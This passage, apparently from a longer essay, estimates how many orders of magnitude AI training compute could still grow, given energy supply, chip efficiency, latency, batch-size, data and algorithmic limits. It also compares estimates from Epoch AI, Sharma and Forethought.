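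Launching the hardware is harder. PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), an opinion column in favour of the project, cites an estimate of $1.3 billion to put a gigawatt of computing into orbit at $100 per kilogram, a price that assumes SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes much cheaper to fly. According to the column, the 456 Starship launches a year that SpaceX wants to make from Texas would lift about three gigawatts. At that rate, launching Starmind would take nearly sixty years, so meeting the 2040 deadline would require several times as many launches or much lighter satellites.

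The same estimate implies a mass of 13,000 tonnes per gigawatt, or 13 kg per kilowatt. At that ratio, hardware able to use the Sun's whole output would have a mass of 4.9 × 10^24 kg, fifteen times that of Mercury. Moving closer to the Sun could reduce the size of the panels needed for the same power, but not the size of the computers. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan includes a detailed estimate of the collectors' mass and leaves at most half of Mercury for everything else. If a third of the Sun's output reached the computers, half of Mercury would allow 1.3 kg of computers per kilowatt, a tenth of the mass per kilowatt implied for a Starmind satellite.

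### Limits on speed from quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any computer can run. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the least time a physical system needs to change from one state to another that a measurement can always tell apart from it. The higher the system's energy, the shorter this time can be, and the maximum rate is

**operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ**

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Seth Lloyd, a physicist, applied this in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as usable energy, E = mc² = 9 × 10^16 J, and the computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure in the 1960s, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second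 per kilogram. Using many processors doesn't get around the limit. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* explains that dividing the energy among N logic gates makes each one N times slower, so the total rate stays the same.

E is the energy a computer holds, not the energy it uses up, so these numbers don't extend the count of orders of magnitude. One joule allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations per second for as long as the computer keeps it. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) gives the maximum number of operations as 2Et ÷ πħ, which grows with the time t as well as the energy, so the bound doesn't set a fixed number of operations per joule.

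*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) gives the limit to the energy efficiency of computation as about 3.32 × 10^33 "operations/J". If this were an efficiency, it would be more than 21 orders of magnitude above today's 10^12 FLOP/J. But the energy a computer uses up depends on how many bits it erases and how efficiently it erases them. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer erased one bit per operation at 300 K, it would need at least 1.6 × 10^30 W, about 4,000 times the Sun's output.

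The quantum bound is also too loose to affect a run powered by the Sun. At 10^12 FLOP/J, the Sun's whole output supports 3.8 × 10^38 FLOP/s. At 15,000 transistor switches per FLOP, as in an H100, that is 5.7 × 10^42 switches per second. Under the bound, computers switching at that rate would need to hold only about 10^9 J in total, the energy in roughly 30 litres of petrol.

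## Whether so much compute could go into one training run

The Sun's output for a year would supply the energy for 1.2 × 10^46 FLOP, but a single training run may be unable to use it all. Training adjusts one set of parameters in a long series of steps, and each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. More computers can shorten a step, up to a point, but they can't start a step before the previous one finishes. They also have to exchange results, and the model needs enough data to learn from.

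### How delays limit a run

In each step, the computers process one batch of text and then update the parameters. Many chips can share a batch, because they can process its texts independently. The work inside the model is partly sequential. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. The computation passes through all the layers once to make predictions and again, in reverse, to calculate corrections. A run therefore has a minimum duration:

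**duration ≥ (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × delay per layer**

Latency is the minimum time a calculation takes, however small it is. An Nvidia A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a layer. Combining results across eight closely linked chips takes another 9.2 microseconds. These delays hardly matter now, because a typical multiplication in a large training run takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. They would matter if a developer divided the work so finely that each chip finished its share in microseconds.

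Epoch AI estimated this limit in its 2024 report on scaling to 2030. A layer has four multiplications in a row, and each training step goes through them twice, so the minimum delay is 8 × 13.7 microseconds, or about 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch rounded this up to 120 and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have used. It also assumed the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues derived in 2022 as the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

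With these inputs, the largest model that could finish training in nine months has 700 trillion parameters and takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP. It would train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens in 230 million steps. That leaves a tenth of a second per step, enough for about 850 layers.

Delays grow when more chips share each multiplication. In Epoch's example of a cluster with 300 million H100s, the delay rises to 400 microseconds per layer and the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch put the limit for modern hardware between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, which is 3.8 to 5.3 orders of magnitude above the reference run. A year of the world's electricity would allow a run 5.4 orders of magnitude above the reference run.

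Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derived a formula for the same limit. In FLOP, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, it is

**largest run = 120 × [batch size × duration ÷ (80 × layers × latency)]²**

The part in square brackets is the number of parameters. The 80 is 20 tokens per parameter times four multiplications per layer, and the 120 is 6 × 20. For a three-month run with 4-million-token batches, 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds per multiplication, the formula gives 440 trillion parameters and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

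The agreement with Epoch's range is weaker evidence than it looks, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and Epoch's report uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's measurement of chip latency. The two estimates also use different inputs whose effects cancel out, since Epoch assumes batches 15 times as large but a model with over eight times as many layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, because squaring magnifies any error in the inputs.

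The latency limit also grows with the square of the run's duration. A run four times as long has time for four times as many tokens and can therefore train a model four times as large, so it can do 16 times as much computation. If power were the limit, it could do only four times as much. Extending the three-month run to a year raises the latency limit from 2 × 10^31 to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP.

### When chips wait for data

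Chips start to lose efficiency well before latency stops a run from growing. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. To avoid waiting for data, it must reuse each number many times, which requires matrices with roughly 900 rows and columns. Dividing a run among more chips leaves each with smaller matrices, which require more data per operation, both from memory and over the network between chips.

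Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing a three-month training run among H100s. At about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only 1.6 orders of magnitude above the reference run, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Larger runs would still be possible, but less efficient. Past that point, ten times as many chips would do roughly five times as much work. Extra chips stop helping altogether only when latency is the limit.

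Connecting all the chips with Nvidia's fastest links would raise the efficiency threshold to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and also cutting latency to a tenth would raise it to 5 × 10^31. The same latency cut would raise the latency limit by two orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut latency further, because the remaining delay would be only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory.

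Using fewer layers would also raise the latency limit. Epoch cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. Those experiments didn't test whether a model could train equally well with half as many layers from the start. If it could, the latency limit would rise fourfold.

### How large a batch can usefully be

Larger batches could raise the limit much further. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, so training needs fewer steps. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and extra text adds little. In a simple model from 2018, a step at the critical size makes half as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch, and a step at ten times the critical size makes 91% as much.

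Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, or about 1.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported that it grows roughly with the cube root, or about 2.1-fold. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, where batches grow much faster than the number of layers, the latency limit rises to 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

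Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the effect in models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical size as the point where training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. It grew with the amount of training data, to the power 0.47, and hardly depended on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as

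**critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47**

with both quantities in tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so the critical size grows about 1.7-fold per order of magnitude. That is between the two earlier assumptions.

But the critical batch size may stop growing. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using different batch sizes. The critical size rose quickly at first, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. They weren't sure whether this fits the growth that Zhang and colleagues found. They also found that an older method of estimating the critical size, based on the noise in each step, gave results several orders of magnitude too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's sixth-root assumption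 relies on the theory behind that method.

For a one-year run, the limit is 7.5 × 10^31 FLOP if the critical size stays at 17 million tokens. If the critical size keeps growing according to Zhang and colleagues' formula, the limit is 1.8 × 10^36 FLOP, with batches of 10 billion tokens. Both calculations assume a latency of 9 microseconds and that the number of layers grows with the 0.27 power of the parameter count, a pattern that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found in existing models.

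| Assumptions | Largest run (FLOP) | Orders above the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary links, three months, before efficiency drops | 2 × 10^28 | 1.6 |
| Fastest links throughout and a tenth of the latency, three months, before efficiency drops | 5 × 10^31 | 5.0 |
| Latency limit in Epoch's report, up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3.8 to 5.3 |
| Latency limit with 4-million-token batches and 100 layers, one year | 4 × 10^32 | 5.9 |
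| Latency limit if the critical batch size stays at 17 million tokens, one year | 7.5 × 10^31 | 5.2 |
| Latency limit if the critical batch size keeps growing with data, one year | 1.8 × 10^36 | 9.5 |

The last row extrapolates to 2.4 × 10^18 tokens, about a hundred million times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' largest experiments. The difference of more than four orders of magnitude between the last two rows depends almost entirely on a property that researchers have measured only in small models.

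### Training across several sites

No single site could supply the power for the largest of these runs, so they would have to be split across several sites, and communication between them would add further delays. Epoch considered data centres across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Combining their results would take at least 110 milliseconds per step, which allows up to 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60-million-token batches, that is enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so distance within one country does little to limit the size of a run.

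Link capacity is a tighter limit. Sending the corrections for a 16-trillion-parameter model through one large 2024 network switch would take about five seconds per step, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch expected more and better switches to raise this to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 by 2030.

Training sites can also exchange results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The original version still made every site wait for the slowest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers removed this wait. A central program merges the copies from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text, and slower sites catch up later.

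This also reduces the computing capacity lost to hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In the Google team's simulations, a single synchronised group of that size used only 40% of its capacity for useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Sixteen independent groups used 86%. However, the real training runs used only thousands of chips.

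According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the model matched single-site training on standard benchmarks. At 20 tokens per parameter, training such a model would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times less than the reference run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that such methods work better as models grow, which makes the small test somewhat more encouraging.

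Companies have already trained large models across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres, though it isn't clear how many or how far apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, but expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Pooling computers over the public internet looks less promising. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that such projects were growing about 20-fold a year but were unlikely to match leading developers' compute this decade.

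DiLoCo reduces the waiting between sites, but each copy still has to take its steps in order. Adding copies would raise the latency limit only if each copy then needed fewer steps. Increasing the batch size faces essentially the same difficulty.

### How long a run should last

A longer run has time for more steps, but it also commits the developer to older chips and methods. Suppose two developers with equal budgets want to finish on the same day. The one who starts later has less time but better technology. If progress makes each dollar and day of training g times as productive every year, a run of t years achieves an amount proportional to t ÷ g^t. This is greatest when

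**best duration in years = 1 ÷ ln(g)**

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training 3 times as productive each year and better chips make it 1.35 times as productive, so g is about 4. The best duration is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate (its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months). The length of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 each year and at that rate would reach 8.6 months around May 2027. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that growth in run length will slow to 10–20% a year through 2030.

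Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile. If algorithms stopped improving and chips kept improving at their present pace, the best run length would be 3.3 years. With total progress of 10% a year, it would be about 10 years, and with 1% a year, about 100 years. Chips near their physical limits would improve very little, so a developer who could use the energy of a whole planet or star might have little reason to stop after nine months.

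The argument is also weaker when developers can change technology during a run. Epoch thinks they can add newly bought chips partway through, so it no longer treats growing budgets as a reason to delay starting. But the chips they buy at the start still cost more for the same performance than later ones would.

### A run spread across a Dyson swarm

Distance severely limits training when the computers surround the Sun. Light takes 16.6 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, so computers on opposite sides could complete at most about 32,000 synchronised steps a year. With 60-million-token batches, they could process 1.9 × 10^12 tokens in that time. The best model for that much data takes only about 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly 500 times less than the reference run, so a single large data centre could train a better one.

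A training run that used the Sun's whole output for a year would need 2 × 10^23 tokens under the Chinchilla rule. If the run took 32,000 steps, each batch would contain about 6 × 10^18 tokens. Even Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of only 2 × 10^12 tokens, so the batches would be three million times too large.

Keeping to that critical size would require about 3,100 steps a second. Light would travel only 97 kilometres during each step. A sphere 100 kilometres across would need a surface temperature of about 700,000 K to radiate the Sun's entire output.

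If groups of nearby computers exchanged results less often, they could keep working while messages crossed the swarm. At a tenth of a second per step, each group would take about 10,000 steps before results could reach it from the far side. No one knows whether copies of the model that had diverged for that long would still merge into one good model.

### How much data larger runs need

Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. Epoch estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. Its estimates range from 100 trillion tokens for existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private text included.

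| Energy or scale | FLOP | Tokens needed | Multiple of the web's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^13 | 0.08 |
| Epoch's forecast for 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^14 | 1.6 |
| World electricity for a year | 1.1 × 10^32 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 38 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs in a year | 3.9 × 10^36 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 7,200 |
| The Sun's output for a year | 1.2 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^23 | 400 million |

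Using every token on the web once would support a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, 2.2 orders of magnitude above the reference run. Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that human-generated data could support runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP by 2030, a range that allows for uncertainty about data quality, growth and repetition. The top of the range assumes that models train on the same data ten times.

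### What could use the remaining compute

Models could write more of their own training data. This synthetic data works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in programming and mathematics. A model can write many solutions, and a program can keep the ones that pass tests.

Epoch estimated how much compute it would take to train a new model on data written by an older model that had a tenth of its training compute. Letting the older model reason step by step makes its output about as good as that of a model with ten times the training compute, but uses ten times as much compute per token. Writing the data then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total is about double that of training alone.

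If that ratio held at every scale, half of a run's compute would go into generating data, leaving 0.3 orders of magnitude less than the total for learning. The larger uncertainty is whether the data would teach the model anything new. Models trained too heavily on their own output can get worse, and imperfect checks let mistakes into the data.

Reinforcement learning and simulation can use far more compute for the same amount of learning. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train its neural network. At that ratio, only 1.2 × 10^44 of the Sun's 1.2 × 10^46 FLOP would go into adjusting parameters, and most of the compute added by another order of magnitude would go into more practice. Computers can run attempts in parallel, which reduces the latency problem, but the model still has to learn from one round before the next can benefit. Go also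 has exact rules that a computer can simulate with little compute, unlike most subjects people want a model to learn.

Training many separate models would avoid the need to synchronise. The Sun's output for a year could train 120 trillion models at 10^32 FLOP each, the top of Epoch's latency range. The models could specialise, or developers could train them as experiments and keep the best. But ten times the compute would then mean ten times as many models, so measurements of how a single model improves with compute wouldn't predict the benefit.

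Inference could use even more compute, because copies of a finished model can work independently. A 440-trillion-parameter model uses about 9 × 10^14 FLOP per token, so the Sun's output could run about 4 × 10^21 copies, each producing 100 tokens a second. These copies might do research that led to better models, but under Denain and Wu's definition, the compute they used after the model's release would not count towards its training run.

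## The total number of orders remaining

The total above the reference run is the sum of the orders that energy and efficiency could each add. The table combines two energy supplies with three efficiencies: today's sustained 10^12 FLOP/J, the CMOS limit for 4-bit numbers, and hardware near the Landauer limit that erases only ten bits per operation.

| Energy for one year | Efficiency (FLOP/J) | FLOP | Orders above the reference run | Range | Largest uncertainty |
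|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 10^12 (today) | 3.9 × 10^36 | 9.9 | 7.0 to 10.4 | Share of sunlight collected |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 4.7 × 10^15 (CMOS limit) | 1.8 × 10^40 | 13.6 | 8.9 to 14.3 | Share collected, then precision |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 3.5 × 10^19 (near Landauer) | 1.4 × 10^44 | 17.4 | 12.8 to 17.4 | Share collected, then loss per bit |
| The Sun's output | 10^12 (today) | 1.2 × 10^46 | 19.4 | 18.7 to 19.9 | Conversion losses and precision |
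| The Sun's output | 4.7 × 10^15 (CMOS limit) | 5.6 × 10^49 | 23.1 | 20.7 to 23.8 | Precision |
| The Sun's output | 3.5 × 10^19 (near Landauer) | 4.2 × 10^53 | 26.9 | 24.5 to 27.9 | Loss per bit |

The low end of each range combines the least favourable inputs and the high end combines the most favourable, so the ranges aren't confidence intervals. The low ends for Earth assume solar panels on 5% of the land, which subtracts 2.7 orders of magnitude. Those for the Sun assume that a third of its output reaches the computers, which subtracts 0.5.

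Today's efficiency ranges from 6 × 10^11 FLOP/J, for NVIDIA's Rubin chips at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 8 bits. The CMOS range extends from one standard deviation below the 16-bit limit to one standard deviation above the 4-bit limit. Near the Landauer limit, the low ends assume that each of the ten bits dissipates 64 kT, enough to hold it reliably against noise. The upper end of the Sun's last row gains an order of magnitude because computers in space could run at 30 K, given enough radiators. Reversible computing might raise the Landauer rows further, but nobody knows by how much.

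A single run may be unable to use most of these orders, because latency could limit its compute to somewhere between 5 and 9.5 orders of magnitude above the reference run's.

### Three published counts

Sharma gets his count by multiplying a civilisation's power by the share it uses for computing and by 10^12 FLOP/J. He takes the power levels from a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation controls the energy reaching its planet, Type II the output of its star, and Type III the output of a galaxy.

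If a Type I civilization spent all its power on computing, it could perform 10^28 FLOP/s. A year at that rate is 8.8 orders of magnitude above the reference run. This is about one order less than the first row of the table because Sharma sets Type I power at a round 10^16 W. His Type II figure matches the 19.4 orders for the Sun, and his figure for a galaxy would be 30.4 orders. Spending only 1% of the power on computing lowers each figure by two orders.

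Sharma puts the joint uncertainty of his results at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction. Much of that comes from converting computation into human-brain equivalents and from guessing how much of the world's computing is used for AI, neither of which affects the FLOP totals here.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets a much lower ceiling. It caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, 11.6 orders above the reference run. Epoch calculated this by multiplying an efficiency of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/J, taken from the CMOS estimate, by 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth in a year. The table's figure of 13.6 orders is two higher because it uses all of that energy.

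Epoch chose the cap to represent the heat that computers would release. It applies gradually:

**usable compute = installed compute ÷ (1 + installed compute ÷ ceiling)**

If the world installed hardware equal to the ceiling, only half of it would be usable. The ceiling also covers all AI computing, including running finished models, so the largest training run would get less.

Forethought adds up the gains from possible improvements instead of setting a ceiling. Better chips give about 6 orders of magnitude, raising energy efficiency from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Running more chips on Earth gives another 5, because Forethought estimates that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could use a hundred times that share, and that solar power could raise humanity's energy supply 3,000-fold. Space-based solar power could then multiply the supply by another billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

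To compare this with the other counts, suppose AI started at 0.2% of today's electricity, or 7.2 GW, and at Forethought's 10^13 FLOP/J:

| Count | Power for computing (W) | Efficiency (FLOP/J) | Orders above the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Type I | 10^16 | 10^12 | 8.8 |
| GATE | 1.6 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 11.6 |
| Forethought, energy on Earth | 2.2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^19 | 15.6 |
| Sharma, Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 10^12 | 19.4 |
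| Forethought, energy from space | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^19 | 24.6 |

GATE and Forethought give similar estimates of how much power AI could use on Earth. Their totals differ by four orders of magnitude, almost entirely because GATE limits efficiency to that of the best ordinary chip, while Forethought assumes further gains towards the Landauer limit.

### Why Forethought gets 21 orders instead of 27

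Forethought's physical improvements come to 20 orders as rounded, or 21.0 without rounding (6.5 + 5.5 + 9). The last row of the first table gives 26.9. Three differences account for the gap:

**21.0 + 2.7 + 1.0 + 2.2 = 26.9**

The 2.7 orders of magnitude are included because Forethought starts from all the world's AI chips, while the table starts from one training run. At a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J, chips drawing 7.2 GW would perform 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude more than the reference run.

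The next 1.0 comes from efficiency, where Forethought starts from a peak of 10^13 FLOP/J and the table from a sustained 10^12. I think Forethought's choice is fairer, because its upper limit is also theoretical, with no allowance for idle time or moving data. Future chips will presumably lose something to both. If they lose as much as today's do, the last row drops from 26.9 to 25.9.

The remaining 2.2 orders of magnitude are energy that Forethought doesn't allocate to AI. It caps AI at 10–30% of electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of primary energy. Together, these two fractions account for 1.4 orders. The other 0.8 is rounding, because multiplying today's primary energy by 3,000 and then by a billion gives about a seventh of the Sun's output.

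Forethought's estimate for Earth looks too high. Its 3,000-fold increase in energy supply would reach 5.7 × 10^16 W, over three times what solar panels at 20% efficiency would collect if they covered the entire planet. Panels on 5% of the land would supply about 13 times today's primary energy. Combined with the hundredfold increase in AI's share of energy, that gives 3.1 orders of magnitude instead of 5.5. Part of the hundredfold increase has already happened, since the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, or 0.8% of the world's electricity.

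### Adding better algorithms

Developers can also get more out of each operation. Researchers measure this with effective compute:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

If a new training method reaches the same test score as an old one with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency is three times as high. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP using the new method then has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

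Forethought estimates how many orders of magnitude could be gained through feedback loops, such as AI improving AI software. Software alone could add about 13 orders, and better chip technology could bring the total to 19. Growth in chip production could then raise it to 24 on Earth, or 33 using the Sun's energy.

The first of the software estimate's two parts compares an AI model with a person. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds. Forethought assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which means GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves 5 orders of magnitude to gain.

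The second part is how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. Forethought's note puts this at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. A longer Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, lowers the 12 to 10, which makes the total 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

### How solid the comparison with the brain is

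The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain is the low end of the range Sharma cites, which extends to 10^17. His central value is 10^16, which raises a lifetime of learning to 10^25 FLOP and cuts the first part from 5 orders to 4. A value of 10^17 would cut it to 3. None of these estimates includes whatever evolution contributed to the brain before birth.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the compute assumed for GPT-6 either, because the company hasn't published a figure for GPT-6 Astra. The six-month run sketched earlier, at 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, would be 1.8 orders of magnitude below Forethought's assumption. The gap would then be 3.2 orders using the lowest brain estimate and 1.2 using the highest.

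The smaller gap may be wrong, because the gap also depends on how Astra compares with a person. A model that still learns some things much worse than people do would need more compute to match them, so its algorithms would be less efficient than the ratio suggests. The longer Forethought paper doesn't name a model. It assumes 10^28 FLOP for a future system able to take over AI research, and allows a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

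For the part beyond the brain, that paper multiplies seven guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
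| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives a factor of about 7,000 (3.9 orders of magnitude), and multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10^13 (14 orders). Forethought considered 14 orders extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted twice, so it reduced the upper estimate to 10 orders.

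The first factor accounts for up to five orders. It is based on treating the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assuming that a person takes in one data point per second, or 10^9 in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla rule, that many parameters would need 2 × 10^15 data points. But the rule describes language models, and nobody knows what a data point is for a brain. Leaving this factor out reduces the product to between 2.9 and 9 orders.

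Forethought notes, as a reason for scepticism, that no measured gain comes close to these limits. The largest it mentions is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. The limits also refer to how much more capability a fixed amount of compute could produce. The compute that could be saved at a fixed capability may be much smaller, because no algorithm could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

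Discussing *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the online forum LessWrong, its author said the method was to interview people about possible gains and have others review the results. He called the estimates of ultimate limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the real uncertainty was far larger than the paper's simulations showed.

Adding the 1.2 to 5 orders for the first part to the 4 to 10 for the second gives roughly 5 to 15. Forethought's estimate of 12 or 13 is in the upper half of that range. It is reasonable to use in a scenario, but it is less well established than the Landauer limit or the Sun's output.

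### How fast algorithms have improved

Past progress is only slightly easier to measure than the ultimate limit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months, almost a threefold improvement each year. However, it attributed 60–95% of the overall performance gains to larger models and datasets.

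The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is a sixfold gain from algorithms each year, twice the earlier estimate, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The paper combined 38 tests into one capability score. It used three families of Meta's Llama models to see how the score rises with compute when the training method stays the same, then attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to algorithms.

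The range is wide because the three model families give different estimates. The first two generations of Llama imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Its scores rose less with compute, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

At a threefold gain each year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, 12 orders would take 25 years. At a sixfold gain, they would take 15 years. At the high end of the range they would take 7 years, and at the low end they would never be reached. Forethought's longer paper counts each order as one year of progress, but the tenfold annual growth it uses includes physical compute as well as algorithms. Forethought expects AI to speed up research enough to make up the difference.

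### Gains that depend on scale

Adding algorithmic orders to physical ones assumes that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier estimate of threefold annual progress implies a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but when the researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model, they could account for less than a factor of 10. The total was still below 100 after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

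They then compared the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it, at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the trend implies that switching to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

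The Chinchilla rule, which corrected an earlier recipe that gave large models too little data, contributed a further gain of 3.7 times at the same scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes together made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The reconstructed gains total 3,360 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the large factors depend on extending the fitted curves far beyond that size. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap. But if the pattern holds, part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress appears only because developers keep using more compute, and that part would slow if compute growth slowed.

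The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. If every transformer in a series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and each is trained on more compute than the last, their algorithmic efficiency seems to grow 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't grow compared with ordinary transformers.

Improvements don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes one by one, and the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x. Together, the changes gave only 7.9x, which is about a third fewer orders of magnitude. Forethought's seven factors could overlap in the same way.

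MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn against extrapolating one input alone over many orders of magnitude. Compute and algorithms are complementary, so today's gain from improving one partly depends on progress in the other. In their moderate forecast, training compute grows another 10,000-fold before reaching power and other limits, and each tenfold increase comes with a 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, as in recent years.

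That ratio can't hold across the whole gap if Forethought's limit of 12 orders of algorithmic progress is right. A factor of 5.4 is 0.73 orders, so 27 orders of physical compute would bring almost 20 orders of algorithmic progress. Algorithms would reach their limit after about 16 physical orders. A total of 39 orders of effective compute (27 + 12) is possible on Forethought's assumptions, but it isn't an extrapolation of any measured trend.

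Models can also do better by using more compute on each answer. In GATE, Epoch assumes that one to two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace about one order of training compute, but only over a limited range. With a hundred times the inference compute, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^31. This tradeoff adds at most one or two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and every answer requires the extra inference compute.

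### How many years the gap would take

Dividing the physical orders by a growth rate gives a time. The columns use the recent rates for the largest training runs (0.7 orders a year) and for newly sold computing power (0.4), and the rate if spending on chips grew only as fast as the economy (0.19):

| Limit | Orders | Years at 0.7 a year | Years at 0.4 a year | Years at 0.19 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
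| Absorbed sunlight, today's efficiency | 9.9 | 14 | 25 | 52 |
| Absorbed sunlight, CMOS limit | 13.6 | 19 | 34 | 72 |
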